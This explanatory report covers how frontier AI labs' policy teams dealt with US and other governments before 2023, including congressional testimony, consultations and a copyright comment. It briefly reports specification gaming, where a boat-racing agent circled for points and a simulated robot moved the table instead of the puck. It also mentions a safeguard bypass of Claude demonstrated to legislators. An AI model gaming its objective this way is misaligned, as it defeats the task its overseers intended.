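# How OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic dealt with governments before 2023

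## Who were the labs' policy teams, and how did they reach governments?

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that build the most capable general artificial intelligence (AI) models of their time. Between 2016 and the end of 2022, their staff testified to the US Congress, answered official consultations, joined advisory bodies and met officials in Washington, London and Brussels.

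Much of this work fell to each lab's policy team, the staff who study AI's effects on society and deal with governments. They knew more than most officials about where the technology was heading, and many officials wanted to hear it. They also worked for organisations that those governments might one day regulate. A briefing on the state of AI could therefore also be lobbying, in the ordinary sense of trying to influence laws or official decisions.

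### The three labs and the people who spoke for them

DeepMind is the oldest of the three. It started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to *DeepMind*, a member profile from Partnership on AI, which brings AI companies together with charities and academics. It stayed in London as part of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Verity Harding became DeepMind's first global head of public policy in 2016, according to Washington Speakers Bureau's *Verity Harding*. She had advised Nick Clegg when he was the UK's Deputy Prime Minister, then run security policy for Google in Europe. According to Jesus College, Cambridge's *Verity Harding*, she founded DeepMind's Policy and Partnerships team, "a research and engagement unit". All three labs typically paired research with engagement.

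In October 2017 DeepMind also opened a research unit called Ethics & Society, under Harding and the technology consultant Sean Legassick. Its aims, according to Legassick and Harding's *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (2017), were to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight people and hoped to triple in size within a year. The controversy was over DeepMind's own use of health data, so the company also had a reputation to repair.

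Harding's successors had also worked for Google. Jennifer Bernal, at one time acting head of Policy and Partnerships, had managed Google's policy strategy on media and intellectual property for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to her OECD profile, *Jennifer Bernal*. Nicklas Lundblad, who led the work by 2023, had spent 13 years at Google, including more than five running its government affairs in the same regions, and had then run technology policy at the payments company Stripe, according to OECD's *Nicklas Lundblad*. Google kept its own public-policy office throughout. The Google job titles that the UK Parliament lists for its committees include a "Head of UK Government Affairs and Public Policy" and several similar posts. That office could speak for DeepMind, so searching official records only for DeepMind's name may miss what Google put forward on its behalf.

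OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) said that being free from "financial obligations" would help it put the public good first. It gave up part of that freedom on 11 March 2019, when it announced a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board kept control. The new arm employed about 100 people, who worked on capabilities, safety and policy. From then on, most of the people who advised governments for OpenAI worked for a company with investors.

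OpenAI's policy work began as part of one person's job. In August 2016 it hired Jack Clark, a technology reporter at Bloomberg, as Strategy and Communications Director. Business Insider India's *A Bloomberg tech journalist is leaving* quoted OpenAI's notice, which gave his duties as "community outreach, policy, communications, and strategy". He still had that title in April 2018, though the biography on file with the U.S. House of Representatives (2018) described his focus as AI policy and strategy. That summer OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Congress that policy was one of its three "arms". *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* described the policy arm's job as research into the social challenges of advanced AI and "providing information to policymakers". By February 2019 Clark was Policy Director.

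The people Clark worked with were mostly researchers. Miles Brundage had a doctorate in the social study of science and technology, and had worked at the US Department of Energy and as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford (*Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*). Amanda Askell was a philosopher who had written her thesis on infinite ethics (*About Me*). Cullen O'Keefe arrived in August 2019, three months after he graduated from Harvard Law School. When he answered questions about the job online the following January, he said that, according to Clark, the team hired people with an "idiosyncratic specialism" and a real grasp of the technology, with or without a degree (*I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*). One colleague, for instance, specialised in the geopolitics of computing power, and another in attacking AI systems to find their weak points.

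O'Keefe divided the team's work into internal advocacy, published research, and "public and private advocacy" towards governments and industry, though he had done little of the last himself up to then. By 2022, about 15 people at OpenAI did policy research, compared with roughly 100 who worked on making its systems more capable. The policy staff also included a more conventional government-affairs specialist, Anna Makanju. She became head of public policy in 2021 after working at the Pentagon, the National Security Council, SpaceX and Facebook, and advising Joe Biden as a special adviser when he was vice president, according to Stanford Law School's *Anna Makanju*.

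Anthropic grew out of OpenAI. It dated its founding to the beginning of 2021 when announcing a later funding round, and it came to public notice on 28 May that year, when Anthropic (2021) reported a first investment of $124 million. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led it. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy, and at least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Askell was among those who moved. Clark, who had the longest record of explaining AI to Congress for OpenAI, was one of Anthropic's founders and took charge of its policy work, which from 2021 included explaining AI to Congress.

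In a 2023 forum post, Clark wrote that Anthropic's policy team briefed policymakers on how AI systems change as they grow and answered anyone who got in touch. He said it also pressed for a few specific things, including better safety tests through NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He named one regular collaborator, Deep Ganguli, from the lab's Societal Impacts team. By December 2023 Anthropic also employed Michael Sellitto, a former director for cybersecurity policy at the White House, according to SCAI's *Michael Sellitto* (2023).

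Founders also spoke to governments. Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer and held no policy post when he appeared before Congress in 2016 and 2018. At Anthropic, a founder ran the policy team, so the distinction between founders and policy staff hardly applied.

### The channels of contact

Invited testimony is the most formal way to reach a government. A legislative committee chooses a subject and invites witnesses. Each witness submits written testimony before the hearing, then gives a short spoken version and takes questions from members of every party. The committee publishes the written testimony and usually a transcript. UK parliamentary committees follow much the same process and call it oral evidence.

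*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) is a good example of testimony to Congress. It runs to several pages with footnotes, and each part ends with recommendations. Clark also offers to hold a workshop in Washington and asks for more talks between AI researchers and congressional staff, so a hearing could lead to less formal contact. A hearing is also the only channel in which elected politicians question the speaker on the record, though how hard they can press depends on how well they know the subject.

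A consultation also starts with a government body, which publishes questions and a deadline, and anybody may reply. US agencies call this a "request for information" or a "request for comments". The lab sends in a submission, and the agency normally posts it online beside those of other firms, universities and campaign groups. Nobody cross-examines the lab. Critics can read the submission and object, but often only after the deadline has passed and officials have started drafting. Anthropic used this route with NIST, which was writing a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

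Governments and international bodies fill advisory seats by appointment or invitation. According to his personal site, Clark took part in a 2017 study of AI by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, and was later a founding member of the US National AI Advisory Committee. He also lists work for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Harding sat on the OECD's network of AI experts in 2018 and 2019. The network developed the first set of AI principles agreed between governments, according to *Verity Harding* (University of Cambridge). Advisory groups usually produce a joint report, in which readers can see who took part but seldom who asked for which sentence. For the most part, only the other members can argue with the lab's representative.

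Official visits leave even less of a record. When a minister tours a lab or a group of legislators invites someone to speak, there may be only a press notice or a set of slides. Officials can ask whatever they like on these occasions, but the lab chooses what to show them. When Clark spoke to the Congressional AI Caucus, a group of members of Congress interested in AI, he put his slides online. He also showed the members Claude, Anthropic's model, and recalled deliberately bypassing its safeguards to show how loose they were.

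Either a lab or a government can ask for a private meeting. Only the officials present can challenge what the lab tells them. The meeting may leave a diary entry, some emails or no record, and whether outsiders learn of it depends on disclosure rules, which differ between Washington, London and Brussels.

The labs' policy staff spent much of their time this way. In 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast from February 2019, Clark said he spent "maybe half" his time talking to people and explaining technical trends to policymakers. He called himself a translator. Companies usually send somebody "like a lobbyist or an ex-politician", he said, who has to ring head office about the technology, and both sides end up poorly informed. Four years later Clark wrote that Anthropic tried to meet every request from policymakers, however junior the person or small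 the country. He wrote that the lab had good information to offer, and that policymakers would probably give more weight later to labs that "showed up" before it was strategic to do so. With the second reason, he acknowledged that giving impartial advice could also earn a company influence.

### What a general-purpose system is

A general-purpose AI system can be used in many ways that its maker did not choose in advance. Explaining this to officials was new in these years, and the labs' examples changed over time.

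In 2018 Brockman told Congress that people had written older software to solve one specific problem, while newer systems learned for themselves. The generality he had in mind was largely in the learning method. OpenAI used the same algorithm to train one system to play the video game Dota 2 and another to control a robot hand, but each system could do only the job it was trained for.

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on text from millions of web pages for the single task of predicting the next word from the words before it. Web pages contain stories, translations, summaries, and questions followed by answers, so a program that predicts them well picks up a little of how to produce each. GPT-2 would continue any document a user started, such as a news report, even though its developers hadn't built it specifically to write news.

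OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and released larger versions in stages over the year. The policy team worked on the release with the engineers. In 2025 Brundage accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about the release (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

GPT-3 followed in 2020. It worked on the same principle but had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. A user could now type three English words with their French translations, add a fourth English word, and get the French for it. It could also draft an email or write simple computer code without being retrained. Systems that learn from the internet also absorb its prejudices, and Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) pointed out that even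 finding the biases in a model of this size is difficult.

GPT-3 was far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But it still posed a difficult legal question, because lawmakers often regulate a product according to its purpose, and GPT-3 had no fixed purpose. A firm that sells such a system can say, with some justification, that it does not know what its customers will do with it.

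Few officials could try such a system. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to software developers, at first only to those it approved, and there was no simple public website where an official could type a question. Clark said in 2019 that political staff in every country he had visited wanted more to read about AI. ChatGPT, which anyone could use in a browser, appeared on 30 November 2022, and within months Clark reported a "huge uptick in interest" from policymakers. Almost all the contact listed below took place before ChatGPT's release, when officials relied heavily on what other people told them such systems could do.

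### Timeline

- 30 November 2016: Greg Brockman of OpenAI testifies to a US Senate subcommittee.
- 2017: DeepMind sends written evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI.
- 18 April 2018: Jack Clark of OpenAI testifies to a House subcommittee on AI and public policy.
- 26 June 2018: Brockman testifies to two House science subcommittees.
- 2018–19: Verity Harding of DeepMind serves on the OECD's expert network.
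- 14 February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and withholds the full version.
- 13 June 2019: Clark testifies to the House Intelligence Committee on faked video and audio.
- Winter 2019–20: OpenAI answers the US Patent and Trademark Office's questions on AI and intellectual property.
- June 2020: OpenAI opens GPT-3 to selected outside developers.
- 21 April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
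- 2021–22: Anthropic staff take part in NIST's work on its AI risk framework.
- September 2022: OpenAI sends EU officials a paper on how the AI Act should treat general-purpose systems.
- 29 September 2022: Clark, now at Anthropic, testifies to a Senate committee.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

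## What did OpenAI tell Congress from 2016 to 2019?

OpenAI staff testified to Congress at least five times between November 2016 and June 2019. Greg Brockman testified twice and Jack Clark three times, on subjects ranging from American competitiveness to faked video. At every hearing OpenAI asked the government to make its own measurements of AI progress, and at four of the five it asked for more public research funding. It asked for almost no binding rules for companies that build AI.

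### November 2016: compete on products, share the science

Brockman first testified on 30 November 2016, before the Senate Commerce subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness. It was the first congressional hearing solely on AI, according to *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Ted Cruz's office. Cruz, a Texas Republican, had invited four other witnesses: Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Andrew Futreal of the MD Anderson Cancer Center. He opened by warning that the United States could lose its lead in AI to China, Russia or others, and that national security might suffer.

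Brockman shared the worry. He pointed out that Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image-recognition contest that year and that South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he argued that the United States should compete on applications but cooperate on basic science, rather than guard its research more closely. He told the senators that the company labs were already "publishing everything they discover", which let them build on one another's results and helped them hire scientists. They gave up little by publishing, because whoever invented a technique was usually the first to use it.

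His example was DeepMind, which had published how its software learned to play Atari games. Google then applied those techniques to save energy in its data centres, and DeepMind kept that work to itself. So by "everything" he meant the science, not the products. Brockman also claimed that open research had benefited the United States by drawing experts there, including many of the Canadians who had helped to start the AI boom. He added that even China's Baidu had opened American labs and begun to publish.

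Brockman asked for more federal spending on basic AI research. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI work in 2015. He cited Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economic adviser, for evidence that the best level of spending on basic research was two to four times the actual level, but he did not propose an amount. He also suggested that the National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's academic research, let its grants pay more competitive salaries, and that agencies fund projects bringing experts in law, agriculture or philosophy together with AI researchers.

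Brockman cited two public contests to show the value of measurement. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set driverless cars a 150-mile desert course, and the best car covered seven miles. Three years later six of eleven teams finished a course that imitated city driving, and by 2016 Uber, Google and Tesla were trying to commercialize the technology. ImageNet, an image-recognition contest that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Stanford launched in 2010, had an even larger effect. An academic team won it in 2012 with a neural network, a program that learns from examples, and set off the AI boom. One of the winners, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI.

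Brockman wanted the government to run or support new kinds of contests, because most tests scored a program on a fixed set of examples, which is a poor guide to how a robot will behave when its own actions change its surroundings. He also expected the field to move from narrow systems to general ones that could handle many tasks, and these would need new tests too. He wanted officials to monitor the whole field and forecast when important applications would arrive.

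His request on safety was smaller. Engineers had treated security on the Internet as an afterthought, he said, and companies were still dealing with the consequences. To do better with AI, he wanted a federal subcommittee on machine learning to meet regularly with industry, so that OpenAI and its peers could learn what officials needed to know and supply "the telemetry needed to calibrate policy responses". The companies would do the monitoring themselves and would not be obliged to hand over unwelcome results.

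### April 2018: norms before laws

Clark testified on 18 April 2018 at the third hearing on AI held by the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on information technology. According to FedScoop, the witnesses came from technology trade groups and think tanks. OpenAI was now talking much more about misuse. Two months earlier it had helped write a report on how criminals and hostile states might use AI, for example to improve hacking tools or turn cleaning robots into bomb carriers.

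Clark argued that traditional controls did not seem to apply to AI. The same AI that finds tumours in x-rays can help to track people. It is software, so it spreads easily, it runs on ordinary computers, and people all over the world are developing it. Inspectors have no equivalent of centrifuges to count. He said the "ethical norms" of developers had to change instead, and that developers should think twice before releasing anything that others could easily use to do harm. FedScoop quoted him putting it more strongly in person, saying that existing regulatory tools "are and will be insufficient".

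Clark wrote that once developers had settled on norms, these could become "templates for law", and regulating AI's consequences would be easier. Starting early would also help everyone avoid "reactive regulation". As evidence that norms work, he said that when outside researchers had shown certain systems to be biased, the operators had usually made real changes "without the need for hard laws". He also cited the AI Now Institute at New York University, whose researchers had worked with affected communities on recommendations for public bodies.

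This evidence was weaker than he made it sound. A firm that fixes its product after bad publicity is responding to pressure, and that pressure does not exist when outsiders cannot examine the product. Fourteen months later, AI Now's co-founder made much the same point to Congress, sitting next to Clark.

Most of Clark's specific requests were for money and information. He wanted the government to pay for more doctoral places in AI, including some for foreign students. Berkeley received 474 applications for AI doctorates in 2011 and admitted 13 people; in 2018 it received 2,229 and admitted 46. Clark wanted the money to go directly to strong universities so that professors would not have to apply for more grants. He also asked for funds to help public universities turn research into companies, and for more spending on retraining workers.

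The effect of automation on jobs was one example of how little anybody knew. Clark quoted a forecast from the consultancy McKinsey that by 2030 automation could destroy between 400 million and 800 million jobs and create between 555 million and 890 million. People could defend almost any policy with ranges that wide. Companies developing self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, and there was little information on where firms and governments were using AI. Clark helped to produce the AI Index, a Stanford-based project that publishes yearly data on AI progress, but he thought collecting all the missing information was too large a job for it.

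Clark therefore proposed that Congress fund long-term measurement and perhaps make one agency, logically NIST, "the pre-eminent measurer of AI". He also raised the possibility of reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, a government advisory body that produced more than 700 reports between 1972 and 1995. He told the members that he and the other witnesses might be well-meaning, but the surest way to get a correct view of a subject was to learn about it yourself.

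He attached OpenAI's new Charter, which set out the principles it meant to follow. According to the Charter, OpenAI still published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Less than a year and a half earlier, Brockman had told the Senate that publishing everything worked well.

### June 2018: how soon general AI might come

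On 26 June 2018 Brockman testified at a joint hearing of two House Science Committee subcommittees on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of system OpenAI had set out to build. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists two other witnesses who spoke. Tim Persons, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office, had led its study of AI, in which OpenAI took part. Fei-Fei Li, of ImageNet, spoke for AI4ALL, a charity that introduces high-school students from under-represented groups to AI research. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon, missed the hearing because of a medical emergency.

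Barbara Comstock, a Virginia Republican who chaired one of the subcommittees, quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI threatened human civilisation. She then told the hearing that "we are decades away" from AGI, and that her constituents were more concerned about privacy, cybersecurity and jobs. She planned to introduce a bill that day directing NIST, which Clark had put forward in April, to support AI development. Her Democratic counterpart, Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, called AI the stuff of dreams but feared it might also be the stuff of nightmares. The House Science Committee recorded that he wanted Congress to consider how the federal government should shape AI.

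Brockman thought AGI might come sooner than most people expected. Progress in AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power (compute), and he argued that data and compute were becoming less of an obstacle. Newer systems could learn from unlabelled text, or from simulations that produced as much data as the computers could handle. Compute for the largest projects was growing extremely fast, and OpenAI knew of more than 45 start-ups working on new computers for AI.

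He left open whether all this would be enough to produce AGI or whether it would take another breakthrough. "We don't know the answer to this question yet," he wrote, and he thought it unwise to be very confident either way. This was a weaker claim than a forecast that AGI was near, but it directly challenged the experts who, as he described them, tried to prevent panic by calling AGI unfathomably distant.

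Brockman thought the main danger was speed, because society could end up in a bad place before anyone noticed where it was heading. He also feared a military race in which countries would feel pressure to deploy an AGI before checking that it was safe. OpenAI had promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Brockman called on companies to find a way to come together before anyone built an AGI, and he hoped governments would do the same.

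Brockman's requests to Congress were much more modest. He said governments should spend more on finding out where the field was, how fast it was moving and what might slow it down. They should also lay the foundations for international coordination, and he thought measurement was the most practical place to start. A government that measures AI has to hire people to do it, and he expected those people to compare results with their counterparts abroad and try to agree on common methods, then on global standards. By the time governments had something difficult to negotiate, their experts would already be talking to each other. He gave no example of this having worked, and governments that agree on how to measure a technology may still not agree to limit it. But measurement was an inexpensive first step that a subcommittee on research could take.

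### The compute figure

Brockman told the subcommittees that, according to the OpenAI study *AI and Compute*, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months for six years, a 300,000-fold increase. He gave Moore's Law, the long-standing trend in computer hardware, as a doubling every 18 months, which would have produced only a 12-fold increase.

The numbers are consistent, with some rounding. A 300,000-fold increase takes about 18.2 doublings, which at 3.5 months each is about 64 months, or five years and four months. In the same period, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 12-fold. The "six years" was a loose description, since a 3.5-month doubling time would have given an increase of about 1.5 million-fold over a full 72 months.

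The comparison with Moore's Law also needs care, because Moore's Law describes how fast hardware improves, while OpenAI had counted all the computation used in a training run. Brockman explained that part of the growth came from faster computers and part from learning to train one system on many computers at once. Using more computers costs more money, so some of the 300,000-fold rise reflected bigger budgets, which cannot double every few months for long. Brockman nevertheless told the subcommittees that OpenAI expected the trend to continue.

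A year later, Clark gave Congress the same figure, a 300,000-fold increase, and added the caution that had been missing. He wrote that the figure implied a great deal of spending, so economic forces could change the long-term trend. He also concluded that AI might progress faster than people's intuition suggested, because nobody has a feel for an increase that large, and that the faults of small systems could do more harm in large ones unless algorithms and oversight improved.

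In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues looked at a larger set of systems and found slower growth, estimating that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. At that pace, it would grow about 1,600-fold in 64 months, far less than 300,000-fold but far more than 12-fold. Brockman was therefore right that training compute was growing faster than the hardware trend, but his doubling time overstates the difference if taken as the general rule.

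### 13 June 2019: fake video and GPT-2

Clark testified to Congress twice in June 2019. By then, OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and had held back the full version of GPT-2, its text-writing system. Brockman had introduced OpenAI as a non-profit in 2016 and 2018, and so had Clark in April 2018. In 2019 Clark introduced it to the House Intelligence Committee as "an artificial intelligence research company in San Francisco" and did not mention investors in that introduction.

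That committee was examining deepfakes, video or audio that AI has altered or invented so that a real person seems to do or say something they never did. Millions of people had recently watched a crudely slowed or doctored clip of Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, and an election was coming. The House Intelligence Committee's *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019) lists the other witnesses as David Doermann, who had run DARPA's programme for detecting faked media; Danielle Citron, a law professor; and Clint Watts, a disinformation researcher.

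In his written testimony, Clark used GPT-2 to show how a general system can be useful for deception. The model could continue text in whatever style a user began, so OpenAI's staff worried that people would use it to write fake news, spread propaganda on social networks, or impersonate someone who had written a lot online. Clark admitted that they did not know how to gather systematic evidence of the danger or weigh it against the benefits of giving the model to other scientists. They decided to be cautious anyway, partly to get researchers to discuss what they should publish.

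Under its "staged release", OpenAI had published a small version in February and a medium one in May, and planned to report in August on whether to go further. Meanwhile, it could watch how people used the versions already out. It was also looking for companies and universities to share the larger versions with privately, so that they could study misuse and how to prevent it. Clark hoped that other labs would adopt both practices. He asked for public funding to study how dangerous knowledge is handled in other fields, such as gene editing, nuclear materials and research on making pathogens more infectious or harmful.

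Clark sorted his remedies for fake media into technical, institutional and political ones. The technical problem is that a program for detecting fakes can also help to make them, because someone with a good detector can train a generator against it until it no longer detects the fakes. Clark therefore wanted research into whether detectors could keep a long-term advantage. He advised combining them with other clues, such as signs that an uploader's account was a bot, and funding the work steadily because no single fix would last.

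The institutional remedies were for social media platforms and the makers of editing software. Platforms could verify that a video had come straight from a phone's camera, and prominently label anything of unknown origin. Editing programs could log every change. Clark wanted the government to create standard ways of measuring how good fakes and detectors were, set up a team of officials who could track AI in areas that mattered to national security, educate the public, and give more money to programmes such as DARPA's.

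He also wrote that he suspected "large-scale regulation" would be worth considering as the technology developed, but that the priority for the moment was better information. Before the hearing he had asked people in AI and other fields for their views. Two common themes in 25 replies were that regulating basic AI research would be unproductive and that researchers should explore watermarks for tools that make fake media, meaning hidden marks that would identify their output. This suggestion for research was the closest the testimony came to a measure aimed at the developers of such tools.

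The members spent most of the hearing on the platforms. A 1996 US law shields them from liability for what their users post, and Citron proposed that they keep this protection only if they took reasonable steps to moderate content. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked whether Congress should go further and treat them as publishers. Clark called it a "whack-a-mole issue", because people would quickly set up new platforms to get around the rules, and he found it hard to imagine controlling speech in that way. He thought Congress could hold users responsible for some of what they posted. Welch then asked who would be liable if a fake video wrecked a company's stock-market launch. Clark deferred to Citron, the lawyer, who said it would be the person who made the fake, according to the House Intelligence Committee's record.

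Clark's objection was practical, and it was stronger for small sites than for the largest platforms, where a fake would do the most damage. It also had no bearing on OpenAI's own position. Welch had asked about platforms and Citron had answered about speakers, and neither raised the duties of a company that builds the tool used to generate the fake.

Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, asked whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open to everyone or under some control, which was nearly the question OpenAI had faced over GPT-2. Clark was on the panel and had just explained OpenAI's answer in writing, but Doermann took the question. He favoured openness because adversaries would learn the methods anyway and the public needed the tools, and Stewart accepted that with some hesitation. Clark had said in his opening remarks that "science runs on openness" but that developers should still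 consider other ways of releasing their work. According to the House Intelligence Committee's transcript, nobody mentioned GPT-2 by name that morning.

### 26 June 2019: "good enough" AI

Thirteen days later Clark testified to the full House Science Committee on the social and ethical effects of AI. The committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) records that the chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson, introduced him as OpenAI's policy director and a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET also published his testimony, though the testimony's opening lines refer to his work at OpenAI and on the AI Index.

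This time Clark left AGI aside and wrote that AI had recently become "good enough" to sell and use widely. He said Congress should ask whom it was good enough for, and at what tasks. In an ImageNet test, a system's five best guesses included the right label for 72 per cent of pictures in 2010 and more than 97 per cent in 2017. But such systems could do much worse with people or objects that were rare in their training data, such as household products from poor countries.

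Clark distinguished failures in how people build a system from failures in how it learns. As an example of the first, Google's photo software had labelled a black man as a gorilla, probably because the company hadn't gathered enough suitable data or tested the software well enough. OpenAI had seen the second kind in its own software. When its researchers told a program to score as many points as possible in a boat-racing game, it circled in a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race. A simulated robot meant to slide a puck across a table moved the table instead. Clark thought failures in building systems did more damage at the time, but that failures in learning might matter more in the long run.

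Clark again put measurement first among his requests. He wanted the AI equivalent of a public weather service, which would track how the technology was changing and warn of problems ahead. He proposed that an agency such as NIST develop a "bias test suite", a set of datasets that anyone could use to check whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people. The government would keep testing products that were on sale or already in use. He also wanted federal agencies to be more open about the AI they bought. In two years of collecting such data for the AI Index, he had found that outsiders often learned of a system only from a vendor's press release, a news story or a leak. He supported the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a bill that would give NIST more money.

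The other witnesses asked for more. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, wanted Congress to require companies and public bodies to assess an AI system's likely effects before using it. She also said companies should have to tell the public when AI played a part in decisions about consumers, and give up trade secrecy claims that prevented outside checks. Clark had offered her institute's work in 2018 as evidence that norms could succeed without hard laws, but Whittaker said technology firms had adopted plenty of ethical principles with no examples of public enforcement behind them, according to the House Science Committee's transcript.

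Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had tested an Amazon face-analysis product that made no errors on white men but erred on 31 per cent of women of colour. She said an Amazon vice-president had responded with false statements meant to discredit the research. A year earlier, Brockman had told the same committee that bias and similar faults were the problems companies had most incentive to fix. Buolamwini's experience was a good reason to doubt that this incentive was enough. According to the House Science Committee, she proposed a tax of 0.5 per cent on the revenue of six large technology companies, which would raise more than $4 billion for independent research and for people whom AI had harmed.

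Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, then asked how to get developers to build in safety when users might not see the benefit immediately. "I think technologists always love competing with each other," Clark said. He suggested contests, for instance to find the least biased system, along with better norms and ethics teaching for developers. Whittaker added that companies should be liable for the harm their systems did, and that the most powerful people in them should bear the most responsibility. The two answers can work together, since a court could more easily decide whether a firm had been careless if there were an accepted test it could have run. But the firm with the worst product has little reason to enter a contest, and Clark gave the House Science Committee no proposal for dealing with that firm.

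At the House Science Committee hearing, Mikie Sherrill, a New Jersey Democrat, asked Clark what share of the workforce AI would affect. "We do not have the data," he told her, and he said he wanted a proper study before anyone decided what to teach children. Haley Stevens of Michigan asked why the country was unprepared. Clark, himself an industry witness, replied that most of the existing data came from industry, "which has its own biases", so the government had to build its own means of measuring AI.

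Two members brought up AGI anyway. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, cited the 300,000-fold rise in what he called "machine-learning power" and wondered what would happen when AI ran everything. Clark advised building institutions now that could cope with very powerful systems later, starting with ways to measure AI. Brad Sherman of California asked what share of AI research went into preventing machines from becoming self-aware and ambitious. Clark described OpenAI's safety team and its attempts to have systems learn human values. Sherman replied, "I don't want to be replaced by a really nice new form of intelligence," and moved on, according to the House Science Committee's record.

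### What changed in three years

OpenAI kept asking for measurement, but what it wanted measured changed. In 2016 Brockman was mainly interested in measuring the progress of research and in contests that would speed it up. By June 2019 Clark wanted a federal agency to test commercial products for bias. Such testing is much closer to supervision, and would have given buyers and journalists evidence against a bad product. But Clark did not propose that companies be required to pass the tests before selling their systems.

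OpenAI's view of openness changed more. Brockman had credited open publication with bringing the world's AI talent to America. In 2019, Clark listed the research community's habit of sharing its tools and techniques first among the reasons deepfake tools had spread so widely. Both were probably right, but by 2019 OpenAI had a system of its own, GPT-2, that it was nervous about sharing. It decided for itself when to release GPT-2 and encouraged other labs to be careful too. Clark asked Congress to fund research on release decisions, but did not suggest that any public body should have a say in them.

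Clark and Brockman had reasons for not asking for rules. Clark argued that software escapes traditional controls, and that limits on techniques for making fakes would also hold back useful research that relies on largely the same techniques. Both men thought officials first needed to know more. This last argument was strong for AGI, which did not exist and which nobody knew how to test. It was weaker for the face-recognition and hiring software on sale in 2019, because researchers such as Buolamwini had measured some of its faults without waiting for a federal programme. Whittaker's proposals for that software would have required companies to let other people examine what they had already built, so the proposals did not depend on predicting the future of AI.

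## What did the labs ask of US agencies and the Senate from late 2019 to 2022?

On 30 October 2019, four months after Clark's last House hearing of that year, the US Patent and Trademark Office began collecting views through its *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2019). One question was whether existing law dealt adequately with AI systems that learn by taking in large volumes of copyrighted material, as OpenAI's systems did.

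### Training on other people's work

OpenAI's reply, *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, is 13 pages long. Four people signed it on behalf of OpenAI LP, the for-profit arm: Cullen O'Keefe of the policy team; David Lansky, the general counsel; Clark; and Christine Payne, a member of the technical staff who had written the announcement of MuseNet, OpenAI's program for composing music.

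A developer has to copy a web page before training a program on it, and US copyright law automatically protects nearly everything people post online. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on more than eight million documents and MuseNet on thousands of music files, so it could hardly have asked every copyright holder for permission.

It relied instead on fair use, a defence in US copyright law that excuses some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it.

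OpenAI relied most on the purpose of the copying. The Supreme Court had held in 1994 that copying is easier to excuse the more "transformative" it is, meaning that it adds something new or serves a different aim. OpenAI argued that people write stories and songs for others to enjoy, whereas a developer copies them so that a program can learn the patterns they share. It added that nobody could read a particular web page by studying the finished model. OpenAI called training "clearly highly transformative" and concluded that it should hardly matter whether the resulting system was commercial.

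The amount copied was harder to defend, because developers often copy whole works. OpenAI relied on a 2015 appeals court decision about Google, in which the judges considered how much of each work the public could then read as a substitute for buying it. OpenAI reasoned that the public can read none of the training data if a developer keeps it private. It added that it needed a great many entire works, and included a graph in which a language model's errors fell as its training data grew. It said little about the nature of the original works, which courts have rarely treated as important.

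As for the effect on the market, OpenAI argued that an author loses no readers just because a program has processed a book, since the program is not a customer.

It then compared training with copying that courts had already ruled fair use. Google had scanned tens of millions of books so that people could search them and see short snippets. HathiTrust, a digital library, had shown users only where and how often a word appeared in its scanned books. Search engines had displayed small copies of photographs. OpenAI argued that training had an even stronger claim to fair use, because those services left the originals largely unchanged while a trained model produced something new.

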